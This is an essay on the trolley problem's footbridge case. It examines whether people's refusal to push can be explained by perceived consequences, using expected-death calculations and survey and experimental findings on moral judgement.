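# Pushing and Not Pushing: Do Consequences Explain the Footbridge Dilemma?

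## The footbridge case and the claim that only the act differs

The footbridge dilemma is a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, which kills him. It is one of many sacrificial dilemmas, which are choices between harming one or a few people and letting a larger number come to harm. Philosophers and psychologists usually discuss it together with the switch case, in which a bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. More people accept pulling the lever than accept pushing the man, although one person dies and five live either way.

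Much of the interest in this difference comes from what it seems to show about ethical theories. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which holds that people ought to bring about the greatest total well-being. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best outcome. A refusal to push seems deontological if the footbridge and the switch have the same results, one death and five rescues, because the respondent must then object to the act itself. But pushing a man off a bridge can have other results. The push may fail to stop the trolley, the man's relatives may want revenge, the police may call it murder, and friends may keep their distance afterward. If respondents have such things in mind, or if such things have shaped how they feel about pushing people, their refusal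 has more to do with consequences than it seems.

### Foot's tram and Thomson's footbridge

The earliest version of the dilemma, in the philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), had no footbridge. It compared two people who can each save five people by causing one person's death. The driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. A judge facing rioters who hold five hostages can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot assumed that the driver should steer and that most people would be appalled at the idea of framing the man, and she wanted to explain the difference.

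She considered answering with the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm one merely foresees when it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. She came to prefer an answer based on the duty not to injure people being stricter than the duty to help them. On this view, the driver should injure as few people as he can, since he will injure somebody whatever he does, but the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others.

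The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the push, along with the name "trolley problem", in a 1976 paper, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020). Her better-known version is in *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985), which also replaces the driver with a passer-by standing next to a switch. The change matters because a passer-by who does nothing lets five people die, whereas a driver who does nothing kills them. Thomson thought the passer-by is permitted to throw the switch, even though doing so kills one person. If so, killing one cannot always be worse than letting five die, and some other difference has to explain why the push is wrong, as everyone she had asked thought it was.

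Thomson explained the difference in terms of rights. Both agents turn a threat to five people into a threat to one, but toppling a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas moving a trolley from one track to another does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Kamm (2024) discusses a 2008 paper in which Thomson returned to the distinction between killing and letting die and asked whether it might eliminate the problem altogether.

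Foot and Thomson treated the verdicts as more or less given and looked for the principle behind them. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) points out that the cases began as a way of exploring questions within deontology. Psychologists later began using them to find out who is a consequentialist.

### What changes between the lever and the push

Descriptions of the two cases tend to run together several features that are worth keeping apart.

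Omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to act with the same result, could well make people reluctant to push. However, Winking and Koster (2021) note in *Small-scale utilitarianism* that the need to act is present in the switch case too. In both cases, the bystander must act to make the sacrifice and can refuse by doing nothing, so this difference between the options does not distinguish the cases from each other.

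A refusal to push is also hard to interpret because refusing means doing nothing. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) describe a reversed footbridge case in which the man is already falling into the trolley's path, and his death will save the five unless someone grabs his arm. A respondent who objects to sacrificing him should grab his arm, while one who just prefers not to act will let him fall. In the ordinary footbridge case, both would refuse to push.

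The cases do differ in the role of the victim's death, which is a side effect at the switch but part of the means on the footbridge. Thomson tests for this difference by supposing that the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The bystander at the switch could still save the five, since he needs only an empty track to send the trolley down. The agent on the footbridge could not, because he needs a body heavy enough to stop the trolley.

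*Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* gives some reason to treat this as psychologically distinct from omission bias. In every domain tested, including littering and theft, people judged violations as less wrong when they came about by omission. The preference for side effects over means was less consistent, appearing for roughly half of the violations when people rated wrongness on a scale, and for all of them only when people had to pick the worse of two.

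Then there is bodily force. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, reprints experiments that he and colleagues published in 2009, which define personal force as force that the agent's own muscles generate and that directly strikes the victim. Pushing with the hands counts, and so does pushing with a pole. Shooting someone does not, and neither does opening a trapdoor under him with a switch, because the explosion or gravity does the work. As Greene remarks, hardly anyone would regard this as morally relevant if asked; a person giving advice to a friend beside the tracks would not want to know whether the job called for a shove or a switch. (How much force alone changes people's answers is a matter for experiments on pushing.)

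A person can be used as a means without being pushed. In Thomson's loop variant, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley fails to reach them only because it hits a heavy man on the way round. Nobody touches him, but the five would die if he were not there. Thomson thought that the extra track could not make a major moral difference and that the bystander may still turn the trolley, although she knew that some people feel more uneasy about this case. She also imagined a footbridge case in which the fat man is leaning on a low handrail and wobbling the rail is enough to make him fall. That seemed to her as wrong as pushing him.

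### How many people refuse

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) report the largest survey of these cases, with 70,000 responses collected in ten languages through the Moral Machine website. Every participant in the analysis answered the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order. For each case, they saw pictures of both outcomes and said what a man in blue should do. The percentages below are averages of the country figures.

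| Case | Sacrifice requires an act | Victim's death is a means | Bodily force | Chose to sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Yes | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Yes | Arguably | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries. The answers that need explaining are those of participants who would have the man pull the lever but not push. Because the same people answered all three cases, the figures imply that on average these participants make up at least 30 percent of a country's sample.

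Of the thirty-point drop in approval, nine points come between the switch and the loop and twenty-one between the loop and the footbridge. The first drop probably does not reflect only the use of a person as a means, nor the second only the use of force. Awad and colleagues note that many people cannot decide whether the death in the loop is intended or merely foreseen. The footbridge also differs from the loop in that the agent moves the victim into the trolley's path instead of changing the trolley's course.

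The absolute numbers are also only a rough guide, because the participants were volunteers on a viral website. Among the about 20,000 who answered a survey about themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. Still, a figure near one half fits other recent data that Awad and colleagues cite, in which acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over several decades and reached about 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990. Refusing to push is common, but far from the unanimity that Thomson found in the 1980s.

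### Two uses of "instrumental harm"

Psychologists use the term "instrumental harm" for harm done to someone as the means of benefiting others. Pushing the man off the footbridge is an example, but pulling the lever is not.

"Instrumental harm" is also the name of one part of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that Kahane and colleagues built because they thought sacrificial dilemmas captured only half of utilitarianism. They started with 94 statements, had 11 moral philosophers review them, and gave a revised list of 77 to an online sample, of whom 960 passed the checks. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items that people tend to answer alike, then helped reduce the list to nine. Five items measure impartial beneficence, the willingness to make sacrifices for the good of everyone, including strangers. The other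 four make up the instrumental harm scale.

*Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* gives the wording of those four. One is about harming an innocent person as a necessary means to helping several others, another about torturing an innocent person to prevent a bombing, and a third about a short period of political oppression for the sake of general well-being. The last, however, is about innocent people dying as a side effect ("collateral damage") when more are saved overall. A high score therefore indicates a general tolerance for harming some people to benefit more, which is slightly broader than the concept the scale is named after.

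Kahane and colleagues found that the two parts of the scale were independent in the general population. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people with mild psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm. So endorsing the sacrifice is poor evidence that someone cares about the general good, since it may only show that they are less bothered than others by harming people.

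### The standard inference

The usual argument from the two cases to a conclusion about moral judgement has the following steps.

1. The outcomes in the switch case and the footbridge case are equal. If the agent acts, one person dies and five live; if he does not, five die and one lives.
2. People nevertheless answer the two cases differently.
3. Anyone who judged by outcomes alone would give the same answer whenever the outcomes were equal.
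4. Therefore something other than outcomes drives people's answers, at least in part.

Some theorists also conclude that people who refuse to push are deontologists. In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an exchange between a psychologist and a philosopher, Conway calls this a non sequitur. People who decline to push a man off a bridge need not be acting on a principle, just as people who rent an apartment instead of buying a house are not acting on a principle of "apartmentness". Kahane agrees that hardly anyone outside philosophy approaches moral questions by applying a theory. This is a good objection to the additional conclusion, but not to the four steps, none of which involves principles.

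The four steps work only if "outcomes" means the same thing in the first and the third, and it is not clear that it does. The scenarios that Gold, Pulford and Colman (2013) gave to 546 volunteers in *Your Money or Your Life* show what the first step covers. A man called Peter is visiting a mine when a coal trolley runs out of control. He knows that if he pulls the lever, or in the other version pushes the miner, one miner will die and five will live, and that if he refrains, the five will die and the one will live. Both versions close with a summary of these options in matching words. The summary covers what happens to the six miners, but not what happens to Peter afterwards, what the dead miner's family does, or how people at the mine behave from then on.

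In the third step, however, "outcomes" must include everything that a respondent who cares only about outcomes would consider, and such a respondent has no reason to consider only what happens to the six miners. Moving from one meaning to the other requires a closed-world assumption, which is that respondents consider only the options and results written into the scenario. The argument works if this assumption is granted. Otherwise, the first step is true of the text but may be false of the situation that respondents imagine.

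Gold and colleagues also varied the harm, and their results count somewhat against explanations by consequences. The gap between lever and push remained when people would lose their legs, break bones or only be bruised badly enough to stay in bed for some weeks. Even with bruises, most respondents judged the push wrong, and very few objected to the lever. Fear of a murder charge cannot explain that result, though fear of retaliation by the injured man could. It is also unclear how many respondents accepted the premise that a man could fall in front of a coal trolley and suffer only bruises. The gap was smaller but still present when the objects on the track were rucksacks, with 92 percent seeing nothing wrong with the lever and 70 percent seeing nothing wrong with pushing a rucksack off the bridge.

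Philosophers noticed early on that such cases would differ in real life. Foot observed that the man on the narrow track might find a foothold and cling to the side of the tunnel, and the driver would not then climb down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge needs his victim dead, so he would have to try again if the man survived. Death therefore tends to be more certain when harm is a means than when it is a side effect. Foot set this point aside because she wanted to know whether the difference in intention matters in itself. Thomson similarly allowed that other things might not be equal, since the five might be Mafia members who had tied the sixth man to the track, but she did not pursue the point.

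A philosopher can stipulate any facts about a case and ask what would be right given those facts, but a psychologist who wants to explain people's answers also needs evidence that they accepted those facts when they answered.

### Three claims about consequences

Someone who rejects the standard inference might hold that refusal reflects real consequences. This could mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

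The claim could be about expectations, that people refuse because they think pushing would turn out badly in this particular case. Winking and Koster mention a likely example, an earlier study of the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, who almost never chose the sacrifice. The researchers attributed this largely to fear that the dead man's kin would avenge him. If they were right, the Yali gave the answer that psychologists label deontological because they were weighing consequences. Supporting a claim of this kind requires finding out what respondents believe would happen and whether their answers follow those beliefs.

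The claim could instead be about where the reaction comes from. Greene favours an account in which types of action acquire an emotional charge from their past results. People may then recoil from pushing because such acts have usually ended badly, even when they know that those results will not follow this time. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) suggests an evolutionary route through partner choice. If people prefer to cooperate with those who would never sacrifice them, the disposition to refuse could have spread because it benefited those who had it. On either account, a respondent could accept the scenario, expect no revenge or loss of friends, and still refuse. Asking him what he expects would therefore reveal nothing about where his reaction came from.

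The claim could instead be that the consequences justify refusing to push, which is a matter for ethics as well as psychology. For example, a rule utilitarian holds that an act is right if it conforms to rules that would maximise well-being if people widely followed them. A rule against pushing people off bridges might be such a rule, even if nobody who obeys it has ever thought about its effects.

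Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If someone refuses to push because he fears revenge that would never come, that supports the claim about expectations but does not justify his refusal. A revulsion that serves people well in ordinary life may lead to four more deaths on the footbridge. Greene himself thinks such reactions can be sensible in general but badly mistaken in particular cases. And even if refusing did turn out to be for the best, people might still refuse for unrelated reasons.

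Any explanation of the gap between the cases must also account for the fact that pulling the lever is an act that kills someone. If every deadly intervention had the same drawback, whether guilt, a police inquiry or the risk of getting it wrong, then subtracting it from the benefit of saving a net four lives would give the same result for the lever as for the push. A shared drawback could help explain why about a fifth of participants reject even the lever. It might also bring people close enough to indifference for a small additional drawback of pushing to change their answer, but then the additional drawback would explain the difference between the cases. The workman on the side track also has a family, so an explanation based on revenge needs a reason why they would be less angry than the family of the man on the bridge, or why respondents would think so.

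## What follows from pushing and from not pushing, counted in full

A bystander who tried to count everything that might follow from a push would have to consider more than the six people in the story, and also how sure he was about what would happen to those six. Some of the possible results would affect other people and so give him moral reasons. Others would affect him, and his reasons for avoiding those would be prudential, meaning they come from concern for his own interests.

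| What could happen | Who bears it | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| The push fails to stop the trolley | The man, who dies for nothing | Moral |
| The five would have survived anyway | The man, again | Moral |
| The man's relatives take revenge | The agent, or people close to him | Prudential for his own life, moral for other lives |
| A court punishes the agent | The agent, and anyone who depends on him | Mostly prudential |
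| Others withdraw their trust | The agent, and people who would have worked with him | Mostly prudential |
| The agent feels guilty | The agent | Prudential |
| Other people copy the act | Future victims, and anyone they save | Moral |
| After no push, the five die | The five and their families | Moral |
| After no push, the families blame the bystander | The bystander | Prudential |

Harms to the agent still count in a moral sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians held that a benefit to one person matters just as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. The agent is one of the people affected. The philosopher Kagan notes that consequentialism counts the agent's own well-being but never permits him to favour it over the greater good. Ten years in prison are therefore as bad when the agent serves them as when a stranger does. They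 are a purely prudential reason only to the extent that he gives them more weight than he would give a stranger's ten years.

### Doubts about the six deaths

Someone in a real emergency seldom knows for certain that people will die without his help, or that his help will save them. *Slaughter of the Innocents* (Lyons, 2013) describes the William Brown, an American ship that struck ice off Newfoundland in 1841. About forty people got away in a leaking longboat whose rail stood 5 to 12 inches above the water. The next night the wind rose, and on the first mate's orders the crew began throwing passengers overboard. One of them, Francis Askin, offered money to be left alone until morning. He struggled violently when the crew seized him, but the boat did not sink. After daybreak, with the danger past, the crew found two more men hiding and threw them out as well. Another ship rescued the survivors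 within hours.

The last two deaths evidently saved nobody, and it is hard to tell how many of the other deaths saved anyone. But the crew had reason to be afraid. The captain and the second mate later testified that a significant wind could have sunk the boat even with half as many people in it.

The same uncertainties matter in American law. A defendant who pleads necessity claims that he broke the law to avert a greater evil. He must show, among other things, that the harm was imminent and that he reasonably expected his act to prevent it, as Cohan explains in *Homicide by Necessity* (2006). Cohan thinks imminence may be the most problematic requirement in cases of shipwreck and starvation, since a rescue ship might always appear.

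### Punishment, imitation and guilt

Even a defendant who met both requirements would probably lose. Courts have almost always refused the necessity defence for intentional homicide, even when the killing saved more lives than it took, and Kentucky's statute rules it out expressly. The Model Penal Code, a model statute for American legislatures, would allow the defence where a killing saves lives on balance, but Lyons reports that courts still mostly follow the traditional rule. A jury convicted one crewman of the William Brown, Alexander Holmes, over Askin's death. A stranger who does nothing runs much less legal risk. *Liability for Manslaughter by Omission* proposes a reform that would allow English law to hold someone responsible for walking past a drowning baby, which implies that the law at the time did not.

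In law, the threat of punishment may not distinguish the push from the switch. Cohan considers throwing the switch an intentional killing too, despite the agent's excellent motives. But the philosopher Nahmias (2012), answering a reader's question on the AskPhilosophers website, doubted that prosecutors would charge the person at the switch and thought they probably would charge the person who pushed, perhaps with manslaughter. If respondents expect the same, punishment is a consequence that differs between the cases.

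Nahmias thought the law would be roughly right to treat the cases differently, for moral reasons. He argued that it is far from clear that someone who pushes is justified in believing he will save the five, and that a society should not encourage people to risk killing others whenever they think it might save more. He added that people usually consider it wrong to break a just law, so the probable illegality of pushing is itself a reason to judge it impermissible, distinct from any worry about going to prison.

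The point about encouragement depends on who is likely to copy the act. If every later push saved five people as reliably as the one in the story, imitation would reduce deaths. The danger comes from people who push when the trolley would have stopped anyway, or who push someone too light to stop it. People might also become afraid to stand near railway lines.

Losing others' trust mainly harms the agent, and it can happen before he pushes anyone. Researchers who tested this report on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog that a person's answer to the dilemma affects how much others trust him.

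*Will I Regret It?* (Pletti, Lotto and colleagues, 2016) provides more direct evidence on guilt. In the study, 51 young adults chose between sacrificing one person and letting several die in a series of switch-type and footbridge-type dilemmas. They rated their emotions about the option they had chosen, and then how they would have felt about the other one, on scales from 0 to 6. Sacrificing the one produced more guilt than letting the group die, by 0.43 points in the switch-type dilemmas and 1.79 points in the footbridge-type dilemmas. For shame, the differences were 0.61 and 2.25 points. Refusing also provoked negative emotions. In the switch-type dilemmas, participants reported more anger about letting the group die than about the sacrifice.

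Participants tended to choose the option that they associated with weaker negative emotions. This fits an explanation by anticipated guilt, but it explains little of the gap between the two kinds of dilemma. The probability of choosing the sacrifice was 0.82 in lever-type dilemmas and 0.23 in footbridge-type ones. When Pletti and colleagues added all the emotion ratings to their statistical model, the estimated effect of dilemma type fell only from 2.77 to 2.34 on the log-odds scale. Participants also gave the ratings after choosing, so they may have exaggerated the negative emotions they associated with the rejected option to feel better about the one they took.

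If people expect to feel guilty about pushing because they already think it wrong, the guilt follows from the moral judgement and cannot explain it. The guilt might instead come from something that doesn't affect the outcome. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, reports two studies by Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano in which guilt, shame and regret were strongest when the victim was close. In the smaller study, with 46 participants, the agent always pulled a lever and only the visual distance to the victim varied. Participants were still less willing to sacrifice a nearby victim.

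### The sum in expected deaths

These consequences come in different units, so this count begins with deaths alone. Let q be the chance that the five die if nobody acts, p the chance that the push stops the trolley, and d the chance that the pushed man dies. Let R be the expected number of further deaths from revenge if someone pushes, minus the expected number if nobody does. The expected number of deaths from an option is the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability.

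Without the push, expected deaths are 5q. With it, they are d + 5q(1 − p) + R, because the man may die, the five remain in danger if the push fails, and revenge may follow. This treats the five as sharing one fate and assumes that a failed push leaves their danger unchanged. Pushing saves lives on balance only if the first figure is larger than the second, and cancelling 5q from both sides leaves a simple condition:

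5qp > d + R

The left side is the expected number of people the push saves, and the right side is the expected number it kills or causes others to kill. The right side would also include deaths from badly judged imitations of the push.

| Illustrative values | Expected deaths without the push | Expected deaths with the push | What it takes to reverse the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = q = d = 1 | 5 | 1 + R | R above 4 |
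| q = d = 1, R = 0 | 5 | 6 − 5p | p below 0.2 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.5, d = 1 | 4 | 3 + R | R above 1 |

If everything else goes as the story states, revenge would have to cause more than four expected deaths to make pushing the deadlier option. If the only doubt is whether the push will work, pushing causes fewer expected deaths whenever p exceeds 0.2. Milder doubts have more effect in combination. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.5, pushing saves one expected life, and a single expected revenge killing cancels that benefit.

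That last example also looks worse when we separate the possible outcomes of pushing. There is a 40 percent chance that the man's death saves the five, a 40 percent chance that all six die, and a 20 percent chance that the five would have lived anyway. His death therefore saves nobody in 60 percent of cases, although pushing still results in fewer expected deaths than not pushing.

Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues note in *Trolley Problems Reimagined* that the most influential forms of consequentialism tell people to choose the act with the highest expected value. Classic utilitarians instead judged an act by its actual consequences, so a push that failed was wrong no matter how good the odds had looked. But a bystander has to decide beforehand, when only the odds are available.

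A person can care about these odds without being a consequentialist. Nelkin and colleagues asked participants whether a man should carry out a plan certain to kill some people and save others from a terrorist attack. Participants were about evenly split on killing one to save two. Most were confident that he should not kill 99 to save 100, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. These answers don't fit the view that only the number of deaths matters, which would favor all three plans, or the view that killing is always wrong, which would rule them all out. Nelkin and colleagues suggest that many people are closer to threshold deontology, the view that people have a right not to be harmed but that a large enough benefit can override it.

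If t is the ratio of lives saved to lives lost that a person demands, the condition becomes 5qp > t(d + R). For someone who only counts deaths, t is 1 and p must exceed 0.2. For someone with a t of 2, p must exceed 0.4, and the bet with q at 0.8 and p at 0.5 falls exactly on his threshold even without revenge. If respondents become more willing to push as p rises, this shows that consequences matter to them, though other things may matter too.

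### The same sum for the lever

Pulling the lever saves lives on balance under the same kind of condition. With primes marking the values for the switch case, it is:

5q′p′ > d′ + R′

Here p′ is the chance that the lever diverts the trolley, and d′ is the chance that the workman on the side track dies. A respondent who looks only at expected deaths, and who would pull the lever but not push, must believe that the condition holds for the lever and fails for the push. Expected deaths can therefore explain the gap only if at least one of p, q, d and R differs between the cases, or seems to him to differ, by enough to reverse the answer. If he thought that a push would save three expected lives and the lever four, he should still do both.

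The most likely difference between the two cases is in p, the chance that the intervention works, because railway points are designed to divert vehicles, whereas a human body is poorly suited to stopping them. Nahmias suspected that doubts of this kind influence moral intuitions, but his test did not produce the results he had hoped for. The chance of death, d, may be lower at the switch because, as Foot noted, the workman might escape, but a difference in d changes the expected number of deaths by at most one. R could differ if relatives are more vengeful towards a man who used his hands than towards one who used a lever.

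There is no obvious reason for q to differ, since the same trolley is heading for the same five people. But a doubt about q that applies equally to both cases can make a difference in p matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that a respondent thinks the five have only a one in four chance of dying without help, and that d is 1 and R is 0 in both cases. Acting then saves lives on balance only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of working. Pulling a lever that works 95 percent of the time would meet this condition, but a push that works 70 percent of the time would not. If the five were sure to die, both actions would easily save lives on balance.

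The gap can also arise without any difference in consequences. A respondent may require a higher ratio of lives saved to lives lost before he will push someone than before he will pull a lever, so his t differs between the two cases. He could then answer differently even if all four quantities were identical, because of the act itself or the way the victim dies. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to measure what respondents believe about the four quantities or get them to believe the quantities are equal in both cases.

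### Refusing out of self-interest

Deaths are not the only thing that a pusher might worry about. Let C be the harm that he expects to suffer from punishment, guilt and lost trust if he pushes, minus what he would suffer from guilt and blame if he did not. C is measured on the same scale as deaths, so that a C of 0.5 is half as bad as one death. Let w be the weight that he gives to harm to himself compared with equal harm to a stranger. If he otherwise counts lives, he will push only if

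5qp − d − R > wC

An impartial consequentialist has a w of 1. Suppose that everything goes as the story states, so that pushing saves a net four lives, and that C is 0.5. Pushing is then impartially better by the equivalent of 3.5 lives. But if the agent counts his own losses ten times as heavily as a stranger's, wC is 5, which is more than 4, and he refuses to push out of self-interest, even though he may sincerely believe that he ought to. With these illustrative figures, any weight above 8 has the same result. C can also differ between the lever and the push, so self-interest can produce the gap in what people say they would do even when the expected deaths are the same.

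Some philosophers would say that he is entitled to refuse. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, discusses Samuel Scheffler's view that each agent may sometimes act partly on what he naturally wants, even if this does not maximise utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* distinguishes a related complaint, that consequentialism demands too much, from the complaint that it permits too much, for example killing one person to save two. A man who will not push because he dreads prison can appeal only to the complaint about demands. A sacrifice that is too much to ask of someone may still be admirable if he makes it. So the harm to the agent might make it permissible not to push, but it does not make pushing wrong unless it outweighs the lives saved even when he gives his own interests no special weight.

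This matters for interpreting experiments, because in some, respondents say what they would do, and in others they judge what is permissible or what someone ought to do. Fear of punishment or guilt can directly affect people's answers about what they would do themselves, which is what Pletti and colleagues asked. It has less bearing on the 42-country survey. Respondents there judged what somebody else should do and had nothing to fear for themselves, yet they still favoured the lever over the push. Self-interest could have affected their answers only if they took "should" to mean what was wise for the person in the picture.

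## Whether respondents accept the outcomes an experiment states

Psychologists can usually make the outcomes of two dilemmas equal only through the wording. Gold and colleagues, for example, ended their mine scenarios with matching summaries. Stated outcomes are results that an experimenter tells respondents to treat as certain.

Respondents fully accept the outcomes an experiment states only if they take "will" to mean certainty, set aside what they know about trolleys and human bodies both while reading and while deciding, and add no consequences of their own, such as a murder trial. They can fail to do any of these without noticing, and an experimenter can't detect the failure from their answers alone.

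Earlier research gives reasons to expect that respondents will not accept the outcomes an experiment states. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Teigen and Filkuková suggesting that many people use "will" for what they expect to happen, not only for what is certain to happen. People also have trouble with suppositions outside ethics. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) cites experiments from the 1950s in which people who were asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises judged the content of the conclusion instead.

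### The odds people have in mind

Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, ran seven studies with 968 participants. Even when participants were told explicitly that an action would have a particular result, they substituted their own estimates of how likely the result was, and those estimates influenced their moral judgements. If using a man as a means also seems less likely to work than redirecting a trolley, an experimenter who compares the two dilemmas to test the effect of intention is also varying the apparent chance of success.

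Shou and Song measured such estimates in two cases modelled on the switch and the footbridge. In the car case, the participant is driving a truck near a cliff when a car carrying five people stops in front of the truck. The participant can swerve and kill a passer-by, or hit the car. In the hostage case, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man off a cliff. In the first experiment, each of 112 participants read one of the two cases and said which action was morally better. They then estimated the chances that the five would survive and that the one would die if they sacrificed him, and the chances that the five would die and that the one would survive if they did not.

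Of those who read the car case, 82 percent thought the sacrifice was morally better, compared with 47 percent of those who read the hostage case. Participants' estimates of the chance that the sacrifice would save the five were also about one standard deviation higher in the car case. Among participants who read the same case, those whose estimate was one standard deviation higher had 3.6 times the odds of approving the sacrifice.

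The text in the first experiment stated only who would die, so the second experiment, with 401 participants, also stated who would survive. The pattern of results changed little. The coefficients that Shou and Song report imply that participants thought the sacrifice had about a 74 percent chance of saving the five in the car case and a 40 percent chance in the hostage case, although the text said it would save them in both. But much of the doubt in the hostage case may have been about what the gangster would do. Participants gave the innocent man only about a 40 percent chance of surviving if they refused to push him, presumably because they thought the gangster might shoot him too. People would have no such worry about a trolley, so we can learn little about the footbridge case from the size of the difference between the car and hostage cases.

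Shou and colleagues later included the original cases. They had 84 participants judge 18 dilemmas, each adapted to trade one life for five. Psychologists usually class nine of these as "personal", including the footbridge, and nine as "impersonal", including the switch. The table below shows the average estimates for the two trolley cases. The last two rows are calculated from the others, assuming the five live or die together.

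| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the five survive if the agent acts | 84% | 69% |
| Chance that the one dies if the agent acts | 80% | 86% |
| Chance that the one survives if the agent does nothing | 78% | 87% |
| Chance that the five die if the agent does nothing | 77% | 75% |
| Participants who thought the sacrifice morally better | 55% | 24% |
| Expected survivors if the agent acts | 4.4 | 3.6 |
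| Expected survivors if the agent does nothing | 1.9 | 2.1 |

As one would expect, respondents' beliefs about the two cases differed most on the chance that the intervention would work. Forty-two percent were certain that the lever would save the five, but only 11 percent were certain that the push would. Respondents therefore did not see the two cases as having equal outcomes. On average, they estimated that the lever would save a net 2.5 lives and the push a net 1.4, although the stated net was four in both cases.

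Pushing still results in fewer expected deaths on the average respondent's estimates, because p in the inequality is lower for the push but not low enough to reverse the answer. This may not hold for every respondent. Across the 18 dilemmas, 50 percent was a common estimate, which may often have meant that the participant had no idea. Someone who answers 50 percent to all four questions expects three survivors whatever the agent does, and so has no reason based on the death toll to push anyone.

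### How much of the gap the beliefs account for

One way to find out is to check whether approval still differs between the types of case after adjusting statistically for the four estimates. The table shows how many times higher the odds of approving the sacrifice were in the case without a push, or in the impersonal dilemmas, before and after this adjustment. The "before" figures come from the raw proportions.

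| Experiment | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Shou and Song, first experiment | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Shou and Song, second experiment | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Shou and colleagues, 18 dilemmas | 2.5 | 3.5 |

(The adjusted figures for Shou and Song assume that they coded the two cases as 1 and −1, as they did in their other models.)

Only the second experiment shows beliefs accounting for much of the gap. Shou and Song suggest that the estimates may have substantially accounted for the difference there, since the remaining effect of the type of case was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.099). But a result that narrowly misses significance is compatible with a real remaining difference, and in their first experiment the gap did not shrink at all. No reduction is visible in the other two rows, but the increases there do not establish that beliefs were masking an even larger gap.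 Adding predictors to a model of this kind tends to raise the adjusted odds ratio even when they explain none of the gap, and the 18-dilemma model also includes personality measures.

Shou and Song also argue that beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. They report that almost all participants who refused had given estimates on which the sacrifice had the higher expected value. The way they calculated expected value weakens this argument. Their printed formula subtracts the chance that the sacrificed person survives and five times the chance that the five survive without help, but both should be added if the aim is to count survivors. With that correction, their average estimates for the hostage case give about 2.1 expected survivors with the push and 2.0 without it, so the two options are nearly equal for a participant who cared only about the number of deaths.

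The footbridge estimates support the same conclusion better. On average, participants expected pushing to save 1.4 more lives than not pushing, yet only 24 percent approved of it. Responses to two other personal dilemmas, which Shou and colleagues call "safari" and "sacrifice", are also hard to explain by beliefs about outcomes. Participants thought the victim would probably die even if the agent refused, so the sacrifice added little to the expected deaths. By their average estimates, it saved about seven lives for every life lost in "safari" and six in "sacrifice", compared with about five for the lever, but only 28 and 25 percent approved of the sacrifice, respectively.

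People who refuse to push may still be weighing consequences. In the 18-dilemma experiment, participants who thought it more likely that the five would otherwise die, or that the sacrifice would save them, were more willing to approve of it. These estimates predicted participants' answers about as well in personal dilemmas as in impersonal ones. Respondents seem to care about the odds, but also about something else that makes the push worse.

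### Ratios, and how close a death is to certain

Comparing expected deaths may understate how much a doubt about the push matters, because most people don't seem to decide by subtracting one death toll from another. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, define an expected ratio:

ER = (people who might be saved × chance of saving them) / (people who might be killed × chance of killing them)

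Participants' judgements followed the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, not the difference. In a test that Nelkin and colleagues describe, participants gave nearly identical average answers about killing one to save two, ten to save 20 and 100 to save 200, although the net number of lives saved rises from one to 100. In another experiment, a man could set off a rocket that would destroy a missile heading for five people but might kill others. Answers depended on the expected ratio, and it made little difference whether the expected death came from a small risk to many people or a large risk to a few. Participants did depart from expected value when the uncertainty was about whether people would be saved rather than whether others would be killed, and that kind of uncertainty matters most on the footbridge.

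Respondents' average beliefs about the trolley cases change the ratio of lives saved to lives lost considerably. Compared with doing nothing, the lever is expected to save about 5.2 lives for each life lost, and the push about 2.9. A respondent who requires four lives saved for each life lost in both cases would therefore pull the lever but refuse to push, without any special objection to pushing. Perceived consequences would then explain the gap, even though the respondent is not a consequentialist.

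But it probably applies only to a minority. Nelkin and colleagues found participants evenly split at a ratio of two to one, so about half of people seem to require no more than that. If they applied the same standard to the footbridge, at least half should have approved of the push. The comparison is rough because the participants and questions differed, but approval was far below half.

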